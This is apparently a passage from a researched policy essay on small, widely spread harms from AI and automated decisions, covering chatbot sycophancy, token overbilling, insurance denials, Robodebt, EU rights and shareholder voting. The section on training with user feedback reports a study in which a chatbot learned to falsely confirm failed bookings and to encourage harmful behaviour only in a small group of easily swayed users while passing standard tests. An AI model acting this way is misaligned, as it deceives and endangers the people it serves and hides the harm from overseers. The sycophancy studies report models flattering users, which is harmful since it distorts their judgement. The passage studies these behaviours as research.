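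*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests why users may not notice the AI's influence. Much of the writers' work had become reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room for coming up with ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But they were watching for words they disagreed with, while the AI was influencing which ideas they considered.

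It is hard to say what one person loses when their view of standardised testing moves by half a point. Even if they knew about the shift, few people would spend two hours pursuing a remedy, and no obvious remedy exists. The larger worry is what Smuha calls societal harm. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. These experiments measured attitudes soon after one writing task, so they don't show how long the shift lasts or whether other influences would cancel it.

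### Flattery that users prefer

People notice sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too much, and they like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

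Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked to a flattering or a critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other participants did, and 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

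Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

Participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the comparison has no neutral midpoint, and some of the gap may come from their reaction to being criticised. The live-chat experiment also had no independent judgement of who was right. It shows that flattery changed people's judgement of their own quarrels, but the evidence that it made their judgement worse comes mainly from the imagined conflicts, where the forum had already decided that the participant's side was in the wrong. All the participants were Americans, and they reported their intentions straight after one exchange.

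Some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot. Someone who is owed an apology and doesn't get one, for example, has no reason to suspect that software had anything to do with it.

### Paying for tokens that nobody can count

Many businesses and developers pay for AI models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of a word. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show how the company that runs the model, the provider, could inflate the bill without changing a letter of the answer. The trick depends on the fact that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways:

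1. A user asks for the oldest city in the world.
2. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus".
3. The provider reports four tokens: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".
4. The user sees the same word either way and pays for four.

At $10 per million tokens, the correct charge for a word the model produced as two tokens is 0.002 cents. A provider that reports four tokens charges 0.004 cents. The user can't tell which charge is correct, even by spending more time checking the answer, because only the provider saw how many tokens the model used.

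One response is to make providers publish the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. Models commonly pick each token from a shortlist of likely candidates, so an odd division such as "Da-ma-s-cus" would probably include a token that was not on the shortlist. The published probabilities would reveal this, which makes cheating harder. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that uses only shortlisted tokens is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

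A provider can overcharge without finding the longest plausible tokenization, however. The researchers' proof-of-concept algorithm splits a few tokens and checks whether the model could have produced the result. It reports the higher count if the result passes and the true count otherwise. In a test on answers to 600 prompts, it inflated one small Llama model's token count by up to 11.2% when the shortlist of possible next tokens was very inclusive, and by 1.8% and 0.28% at two progressively stricter settings. The extra revenue more than covered the computing cost of the check.

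For a customer whose correct bill is $200 a year, those percentages come to $22.40, $3.60 and 56 cents. Across 10 million such customers, the provider would take $224 million, $36 million or $5.6 million. The method worked only when the model's randomness setting was fairly high, as it often is for creative writing. But a provider that published no probabilities would face no such check, and could split as many tokens as it was willing to risk.

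Competition could make the problem worse by rewarding providers that overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a rival running the same model advertises $8 but reports 25% more tokens. Both charge the same for each answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper, so customers who shop around will leave the honest provider for the dishonest one.

Artola Velasco and colleagues do not accuse any provider of doing this. They acknowledge that it would breach the provider's own terms and risk its reputation, but say that companies have taken such risks before when buyers could not check what they were getting, as when carmakers falsified emissions data.

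They propose charging by the character. If a token averages four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, which the user can count, and costs 0.002 cents however it is split into tokens. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that charge by the character remove the incentive to misreport. The provider can keep the same average profit but would lose money on some answers, particularly in languages where each token covers fewer characters. It could also still make the model wordier, though customers would see the extra words.

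Counting characters works only for text that the customer can see. Some models write out long reasoning before answering, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes how providers bill for this reasoning while hiding it. The paper proposes software that uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. Customers could run it on their own, although an estimate is more likely to expose a doubled bill than a 2% overcharge.

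Other checks need more access than a customer has. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a trusted auditor who can use the provider's model needs only about 70 queries to catch a provider that misreports. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents, where one request can set off many calls through a broker and a bill may count the same genuine call twice. Providers issue signed receipts that can be matched to the calls the customer authorised. This slows the service very little, but providers have to agree to take part.

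### When ratings reward the harm

The results on advertising and flattery suggest that user ratings could mislead a deployer that relies on them to judge whether its chatbot treats people well. The problem gets worse if the deployer also trains the model on those ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Another AI model played the user and rated conversations thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the rated conversations. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error. After training, the chatbot would tell them the booking had gone through, or try to talk them out of going.

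In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when gameable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from information about their background. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice.

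On a service with 10 million users, 2% is 200,000 people. The other 9.8 million could try the chatbot and truthfully report that it behaves well. A worried relative or a journalist who tested it would probably see the good behaviour too, and the people it harmed would give it a thumbs up.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the model that targeted the 2%. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved scores on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced the false confirmations with more attempts to talk users out of the trip, which are harder to detect.

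Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, wrote the vulnerability into them, and tested models that were small by today's standards. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward bad behaviour in some situations. That is easy to believe, since ordinary people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave flattering advice higher marks. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. These studies don't show how often commercial training goes wrong in the same way. Users can also notice flattery when there is enough of it, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, though a chatbot that flattered only the users who liked flattery would be much less likely to cause an outcry.

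### Labels and warnings

Several experiments suggest that requiring deployers to disclose what a system is doing may do little to protect people if the label says only where a message came from. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated it lower, but its flattery affected them just as much. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the writing assistant's possible bias, either before or after they used it, and neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

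Labels do work in some cases. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images modestly reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels probably help more with images than with arguments because a photograph of an event is weak evidence once people know that software made it, while the strength of an argument for buying a book or abolishing a law doesn't depend on who wrote it.

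A warning can also work by giving people a reason to think the system is biased against them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Beforehand, some participants read that the model was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning cut the change in their beliefs by 28%. These participants wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer message, which said that models have biases that AI companies try to correct, had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings.

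A pointed warning reduces persuasion more than a bland one, but about three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained even after the most pointed warning. The warning also did harm in this experiment, because the chatbot was correcting misconceptions. Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the most pointed one. Warnings that make people distrust everything an AI tells them will also lead them to reject some good advice.

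A more basic problem with advertising labels is that people overlook them. In the study by Tang and colleagues, about half the participants shown a "Sponsored" label said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. The label did lower the ratings people gave the chatbot, so it had some effect on trust.

Salvi and colleagues made their disclosure much harder to miss by warning people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and by labelling each sponsored book. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. They designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller effect. The 35.1% detection score in this group is hard to interpret, because someone who read the label might not have thought of open sponsorship as bias. But when the researchers later explained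 the whole experiment, people in this group gave up their books at the same rate as people who had seen no label, which suggests they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label.

The labelled chatbot also got more people to choose sponsored books than the covert one, 55.5% against 40.7%, because the instruction to be subtle made the models tone down their persuasion. On these figures, a deployer would do better to label its advertisements and push them hard than to hide them. A law requiring labels would then do it little harm, and it could point to the label if anyone complained.

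## Records of appeals and complaints against automated decisions

When a health insurer refuses to pay, it usually sends the patient a letter. Unlike most users in the chatbot experiments, the patient then knows about the loss and who caused it. Records of appeals can therefore show how many people who know about a loss demand a remedy, and whether their demands change anything.

US health insurance has the best records of appeals and complaints. The losses are often far larger than $30, so people probably contest small, widely spread harms even less often than these records suggest. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large insurers reported using AI for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before a treatment, and 44% for deciding claims. The published records don't show whether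 AI made or contributed to a given denial.

### How often people appeal

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has analysed two large sets of records. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts refusals to pay for care that patients have already had, in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts refusals to approve care in advance, in private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans.

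| 2024 | HealthCare.gov | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | about 85 million (in-network) | 4.1 million |
| Appeals | at least 262,982 (0.3%) | about 470,000 (11.5%) |
| Denials that nobody appealed | about 84.7 million | about 3.6 million |
| Result of appeals | insurers upheld 66% | insurers overturned 80.7%, fully or in part |

The HealthCare.gov total of denials overstates how many patients lost money. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. If a clinic files a new claim and the insurer pays it, the original still counts as a denial. Another 36% of the reasons were "other", and only 5% concerned medical necessity. The figure for appeal outcomes is also slightly uncertain, because the 165,863 denials that KFF counts as upheld are 63% of the appeals, not 66%.

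The Medicare Advantage figures are more telling because each denial concerns care requested for a patient. Nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials, even though patients waiting for treatment have a strong reason to appeal and their doctors can do it for them.

Appeals become more common as the stakes rise. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares denials for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, where the average Medicare payment is $16,000, 31% for inpatient rehabilitation ($24,000), and 36% for long-term care hospitals ($43,000). Nearly two-thirds of denials went unchallenged even for the most expensive type of stay. Cost may not fully explain the differences in appeal rates, because patients in the three groups also differ in how ill they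 are and how much help they have.

### Would the other denials have been overturned?

The 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed were probably more justified, on average, than the appealed ones. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and a doctor who knows that a request broke the rules probably won't appeal. If insurers had overturned the unappealed denials at the 80.7% rate for appealed ones, they would have approved another 2.9 million requests at least in part, so that figure is probably too high an estimate of how many appeals would have succeeded. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, so the original denial may have been reasonable.

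Success rates also depend on the claim and who makes it. *Variation in medical claim denials* describes a large set of claims in which between 46% and 71% of initial denials were overturned, depending on the type of claim and whether the provider served many poor patients.

The Medicare Advantage records show that insurers reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total. If everyone had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from slightly above 9% to 80% or more.

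The trend suggests that well over 9% of all denials would be overturned if they were all appealed. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If the extra appeals had been much weaker than the earlier ones, the success rate should have fallen noticeably, but it stayed above 80% every year. This evidence is weak, because insurers' practices may have changed over the same period.

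*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers overturned 95% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. Patients have sued over software that naviHealth used to predict how much care people need, but the inspector general's figures do not isolate the software's effect.

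### Automatic independent review

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans have to start a second, external appeal themselves. They filed at least 5,881 of these in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld and roughly one for every 14,500 original denials.

Automatic independent review may also change how insurers handle appeals before cases reach the reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares how often the largest insurers overturned standard prior-authorisation denials on appeal in 2025. The rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, the only one of the three programmes with automatic independent review, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov.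 The inspector general has suggested that insurers check their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will review any they uphold. Losing those reviews can also damage their reputation, because it lowers a plan's public star rating.

Data from individual insurers give mixed support for this explanation. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% on HealthCare.gov, as one would expect if automatic review raised the overturn rate. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, where there is no automatic review. The three markets also serve different patients who need different treatments, so comparing them can't show whether automatic review is the cause.

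If the explanation is right, a high success rate on appeal could partly be a sign that the review system works. An insurer might also give up a defensible denial to avoid the reviewer, which would be another reason not to apply that rate to denials nobody appealed. Automatic review doesn't help patients who never make the first appeal.

### Why people stay silent

Rational apathy explains some of the silence, but ignorance of the right to complain seems to explain more. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reports a 2023 survey of insured working-age Americans. Fewer than half of those who received a bill they thought their insurance should have covered had challenged it. The others could give more than one reason:

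- 54% were not sure they had the right to challenge the bill.
- 29% said the amount was too small to be worth the trouble.
- 25% did not know whom to contact.
- 25% did not have time.

The second answer describes rational apathy in almost the same words as the theory. Among people with high incomes, 41% gave it, compared with 22% of those with the lowest incomes. That fits the theory, since $100 matters less to someone who earns more, and an hour of their time is usually worth more. But people who don't know that they can appeal never consider whether an appeal is worth it.

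Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, found similar confusion among people whose insurer had denied a claim. Of these, 69% did not know whether they had a right to appeal and 86% did not know which government agency to call. Only 15% had filed a formal appeal over their biggest insurance problem, but 84% had tried to solve it in some way, such as by calling the insurer or asking a doctor for help.

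Official records miss many complaints, which partly explains why surveys find much higher appeal rates than the 0.3% on HealthCare.gov. People also remember a serious refusal better than a rejected lab fee, and many claims fail between clinic and insurer without the patient hearing about it. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of privately insured people who reported a denial said someone had appealed it. Many of the rest thought an appeal would make no difference.

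Of the people who challenged an insurer's refusal to pay for care they had already received, only a third said the insurer reduced or cancelled what they owed. Federal rules limit independent review to disputes about medical necessity, so most kinds of denial don't qualify.

Better notices can lead more people to seek help. Connecticut made insurers put a plain-language notice about the state's free assistance programme on the front page of every denial, and Pollitz and colleagues report that referrals to the programme rose. Such notices are a cheap way to help people who don't know their rights, but they wouldn't help those who find the amount too small to pursue.

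### When refusing costs almost nothing

A deployer has to spend money on refusing people as well as on handling appeals, and automation can make the refusals cheap. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described how this happened at the insurer Cigna.

According to former executives, a doctor's review of a claim could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than examining it. Cigna then built a system that checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company accepted it. The system flagged claims that did not match, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had designed the system to speed up payment.

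In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal. In another, from 2014, staff considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They expected this to save about $2.4 million a year by refusing 17,800 claims that Cigna had been paying, and Cigna added the test. The savings come to about $135 a claim, which is much closer to a small, widely spread harm than a $43,000 hospital stay is. Some of the refused tests may have been unnecessary, as the doctor who developed the system argued, so the $2.4 million may not all be a loss to patients.

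Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when one of Cigna's doctors rejected his claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previous record of the vitamin deficiency the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer disagreed, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test. The reviewer's decision did not require Cigna to review any of the other claims its doctors had rejected in the same batches.

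### Repeat players and Robodebt

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, explains why such victories often change so little. Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely make legal claims, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which face the same kind of dispute repeatedly. A repeat player can tolerate losing one case but cares about the rule that will govern later ones, so it can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to set a helpful precedent. A one-shotter mostly wants to win the current case and has little reason to turn down a good settlement to set a precedent that would help other people.

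Galanter offered this as speculation about how legal systems work. Australia's Robodebt scheme later followed the pattern closely. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It used "income averaging", which spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make them appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were on benefits, and the system would demand money back.

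Robodebt used simple automated calculations, not machine learning, but it shows how few wrong automated decisions can reach an appeal tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the Australian government had raised 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. The tribunal that heard appeals dealt with only 0.05% of these cases.

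Many of the people who did appeal won. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging. Other counts are lower, such as Carney's 220 rulings that the scheme was invalid. But the first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. If the government had appealed to the second tier, the arguments would probably have become public, but it appealed none of Carney's 220 cases.

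People who won their appeals against Robodebt no longer owed the money, but the scheme continued. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Two people eventually took the government to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first person's debt shortly before the hearing in 2019, which left the court with nothing to decide. It cancelled the second person's debt too, but would not pay interest on the money it had already taken. That case therefore went ahead, and the court ruled against the scheme. Robodebt might have lasted longer if the government had paid the interest.

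Officials also used the shortage of appeals to defend the scheme. A spokeswoman told YourLifeChoices, an Australian website, that the tribunal had set aside less than 0.1% of the debts. But the tribunal saw few of the debts, and it set aside a third of the first 400 or so cases it decided, according to SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*.

The success rate on appeal can understate how often a system is wrong, as well as overstate it. Only about a third of the early Robodebt appeals succeeded, yet later investigations showed that hundreds of thousands of the unchallenged debts were unlawful. Some of the debts that the tribunal upheld may have rested on better evidence than averaging by the time it saw them. For health insurance, nobody knows how many unappealed denials were wrong.

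The Australian government accepted in full 49 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now advises every agency to learn from tribunal decisions. This matters more to the affected public than a slightly better complaints form would, because officials could have stopped most of the debts by acting on a single ruling in 2017.

### Individual rights in EU law

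The European Union gives individuals broader rights against automated decisions than the United States does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

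The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 of the GDPR fairly broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a $30 overcharge would probably not count as a significant effect.

Nobody publishes a full count of how often people use Article 22 of the GDPR. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), by Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, collects more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of official guidance from across Europe, four years after the law took effect. Such a collection would not include requests that companies settled privately, so its small size is better evidence that the article rarely produces public decisions than that people rarely invoke it.

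The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The complainant need not have been harmed, so a journalist or relative could complain on behalf of people who haven't noticed a problem. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a remedy. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, ask the deployer to explain the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

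Both articles apply from 2 August 2026, which is too recent for a record of use. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has also postponed until 2 December 2027 the main rules for the high-risk uses that Article 86 covers, so people may find it hard to enforce the right to an explanation before then.

Social media gives a better idea of what happens when appealing is easy. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and offer a free way to complain. Complaining often takes a few taps, and users file millions of complaints. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost, but has to find one and submit the case. These bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. The three platforms remove tens of millions of posts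 in the EU in six months, so the bodies reviewed fewer than one case for every 10,000 removals.

The bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, so weak complaints are unlikely to be the main reason so few people went to them. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, which may put some people off. Users also get a notice when a post is removed, which makes a removal easier to spot than a hidden charge.

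### Software that writes the appeal

AI can now do much of the work of appealing. According to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, the American company Claimable charges $50 for a letter that sets out the medical and legal arguments, and says that 75% of its appeals succeed. At that rate, a letter is worth buying for any loss above about $67, not counting the customer's time. That would include van Terheyden's $350 blood test but not the $30 overcharge, although a general-purpose chatbot can draft a letter for less.

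The 75% figure does not show that using the software makes an appeal more likely to succeed. The company reported the figure, covers only selected illnesses and drugs, and has customers who believed in their cases enough to pay $50. Medicare Advantage patients already won 80.7% of their appeals in 2024. A fair test would compare appeals of similar denials with and without the software.

Researchers have so far mostly measured the quality of AI-written letters to insurers. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that doctors had checked. The letters averaged above 97% on a scoring guide and contained no invented clinical facts, but they were weaker on administrative details, which the models could not know without access to other records. These letters were requests for approval rather than appeals, and no insurer ruled on them. In *Decreasing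 Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested four models on appeal letters, but for only one simulated case. Mello and colleagues conclude that evidence about how well AI works in insurance remains scarce.

The larger benefit could come from more people appealing, even if each appeal is no more likely to succeed. Suppose every appeal over the $135 nerve test succeeds but costs the insurer $300 to process. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer saves an average of about $113 for each test it refuses. If more than 31% appeal, refusing costs more than paying, and the insurer would do better to approve the test for everyone, including patients who would never have appealed.

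That result depends on appeals being expensive to process. If the insurer also automates appeals and the cost falls to almost nothing, refusing claims remains profitable as long as anyone doesn't appeal. It would be even more profitable if the software rejected some valid appeals. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, has warned of an "AI arms race" in which insurers respond to patients' new tools with more AI.

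Healthcare Economist (2026), a health-policy blog, reports that AI is reducing the cost of each prior authorisation while increasing the number of exchanges needed. One provider complained that bots keep asking questions, so the queue of cases to review keeps growing. Mello and colleagues describe a problem with tools that predict which appeals will succeed. If the tools learn from insurers' past behaviour, they will steer patients away from appealing to the insurers that have refused most often, which rewards those insurers for refusing.

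Requiring a person to decide appeals can slow this race by keeping refusals expensive. The Digital Services Act already forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. But a reviewer who spends only a second or two on each case, as Cigna's doctors did, adds almost no cost, and one who reads only an AI summary may simply agree with it. Mello and colleagues recommend requiring insurers to attest that a medical professional decides complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file.

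Regulators would also need to know which refusals involved AI. A bill before the US Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. With matching data on appeals, researchers could check whether patients appeal automated denials less often than human ones, and whether those appeals succeed more often.

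## Shareholder voting as a record of small stakeholders staying silent

Shareholders in large companies resemble the users in the $30 example. There are many of them, most have little at stake in any one company, and others run the business and may gain at their expense. But shareholders also get a notice before each meeting and a vote that the company must count, and brokers' records show who voted. Those records are probably the best evidence of what people with small stakes do when they have a way to object.

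In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how large American companies had sold shares to so many people that often no owner held enough to direct the business. Salaried managers ran it instead, which Berle and Means called the separation of ownership and control. These managers could act partly for their own benefit, for example by paying themselves too much. The owners could still vote them out, but only if enough owners took the trouble to vote.

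### The chance of casting the deciding vote

The test for contesting a loss also applies to voting. A shareholder who cares only about money will vote if P × B is greater than C, where P is now the chance that their vote changes the result, B is the gain if the better side wins, and C includes the time needed to work out which side is better.

Suppose someone owns $5,000 of shares in a company worth $50 billion, and a proposal would raise the company's value by 1%. The shareholder would gain $50. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, the expected gain from voting (P × B) is 0.005 cents. If the shareholder's time is worth $30 an hour, that justifies about six thousandths of a second of reading. At the same odds, a shareholder would need a $50 million holding to justify one minute. Yet the proposal is worth $500 million to the shareholders as a group.

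A small shareholder has little reason to vote mainly because one vote is unlikely to decide the result. A shareholder who was certain to decide it could sensibly spend an hour and a half on the question. Voting is therefore a harder test of whether people with small stakes will act than the volunteer experiments, in which one person's effort was enough. But a vote takes minutes, while the refund in the $30 example takes two hours.

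### Who votes

Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022), in *Retail shareholder participation in the proxy process*, studied retail shareholders, people who invest for their own accounts. They obtained anonymous records from Broadridge, which handles voting for most American brokers. The records cover 46 million accounts and nearly 18,000 shareholder meetings between 2015 and 2017, and include the people who did not vote.

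On average, only 11% of accounts voted at a given meeting. These accounts held 32% of retail shares, because larger holders vote more. Over the three years, about 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted at least once. Turnout was 3% in the fifth of accounts with the smallest portfolios, which averaged $588, and 15% in the top fifth, which averaged almost $650,000.

Rich people might vote more for reasons unrelated to their stake, so Brav and colleagues also compared each investor's voting across companies and over time. The same investor was more likely to vote at companies where they owned a larger share, and became more likely to vote after buying more of a company. Both results fit the formula, as does the higher turnout when a company was doing badly or had called a special meeting, often to decide something important such as a merger.

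The best evidence on how effort affects turnout comes from companies that switched, during the study, between mailing shareholders a full package with a paper ballot and mailing them a one-page notice that directed them to a website. The switch affected only shareholders who had not chosen a delivery method themselves. When a company stopped sending the package, turnout among these shareholders fell from roughly 9% to 6%. When a company started sending it, turnout rose from roughly 6% to 10%.

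The drop came from people who had voted by mail or telephone the year before, since the notice did not let them vote that way. Having to go online to vote cut their turnout by 45 percentage points, even though the information was still on the website. People who had voted online kept voting as before. A deployer might see a similar drop in complaints if it stopped taking them by email reply and required a form on another website.

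The formula wrongly predicts that the smallest holders never vote. Among accounts that owned less than a billionth of a company (under $100 of shares in a company worth $100 billion), turnout was 2.7%. Some people voted even when a single institution owned more than half the shares and nobody else could change the result. Brav and colleagues add a term, D, for what people get from voting itself, such as satisfaction or a sense of duty. Shareholders voted more in counties with high turnout in political elections, which suggests that voting is partly a habit.

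How much this helps depends on how many people a forum requires. If 2.7% of the 10 million users in the $30 example complained, the deployer would get 270,000 complaints, and one good complaint might be enough. But 2.7% is far too few to carry a vote that needs a majority.

Not voting is also poor evidence of approval. Among the accounts that voted, 58% backed management on every item, and they held 76% of the shares voted, so smaller voters dissented more often. Occasional voters were also far more likely than regular voters to support proposals from other shareholders. If people who never vote are more like the occasional voters, managers face less opposition than they would at full turnout. Nobody can check this, because people who never vote leave no record of what they want.

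Turnout has not improved much since. Tae, Callan and Donowitz report in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments* that retail investors voted 28% of their shares in 2025, the lowest rate in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6%. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that retail investors owned 6 billion more shares in 2026 and voted 2 billion more. The increase in votes was about a third of the increase in shares, which is above 28%, so the overall retail rate probably rose a little.

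### Professionals who vote for other people

Most shares in large American companies now belong to institutions such as pension funds and index funds, which pool the savings of millions of people. Brav and colleagues describe many of these institutions as effectively obliged to vote. A large fund also has a real chance of deciding a close result, so pooling fixes both the low turnout among small shareholders and the low odds that their votes will change the outcome.

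An index fund manager gains much less than the fund's investors from voting their shares well. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, 2019) makes this argument. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares and charges its investors 0.1% a year. A proposal that raises the company's value by 1% earns the investors $10 million but raises the manager's fees by only $10,000 a year. If studying the proposal properly costs $50,000, the investors would want the manager to do it, but the manager would need five years to earn the money back. The work would not win the manager any customers, because competing funds that track the same index would get the same gain without paying for it.

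Bebchuk and Hirst add that fund managers have reasons to side with executives. For example, the managers often want to run the retirement plans of the companies whose shares they vote. An intermediary can therefore cast every vote and still put less effort into voting than the people it represents would want.

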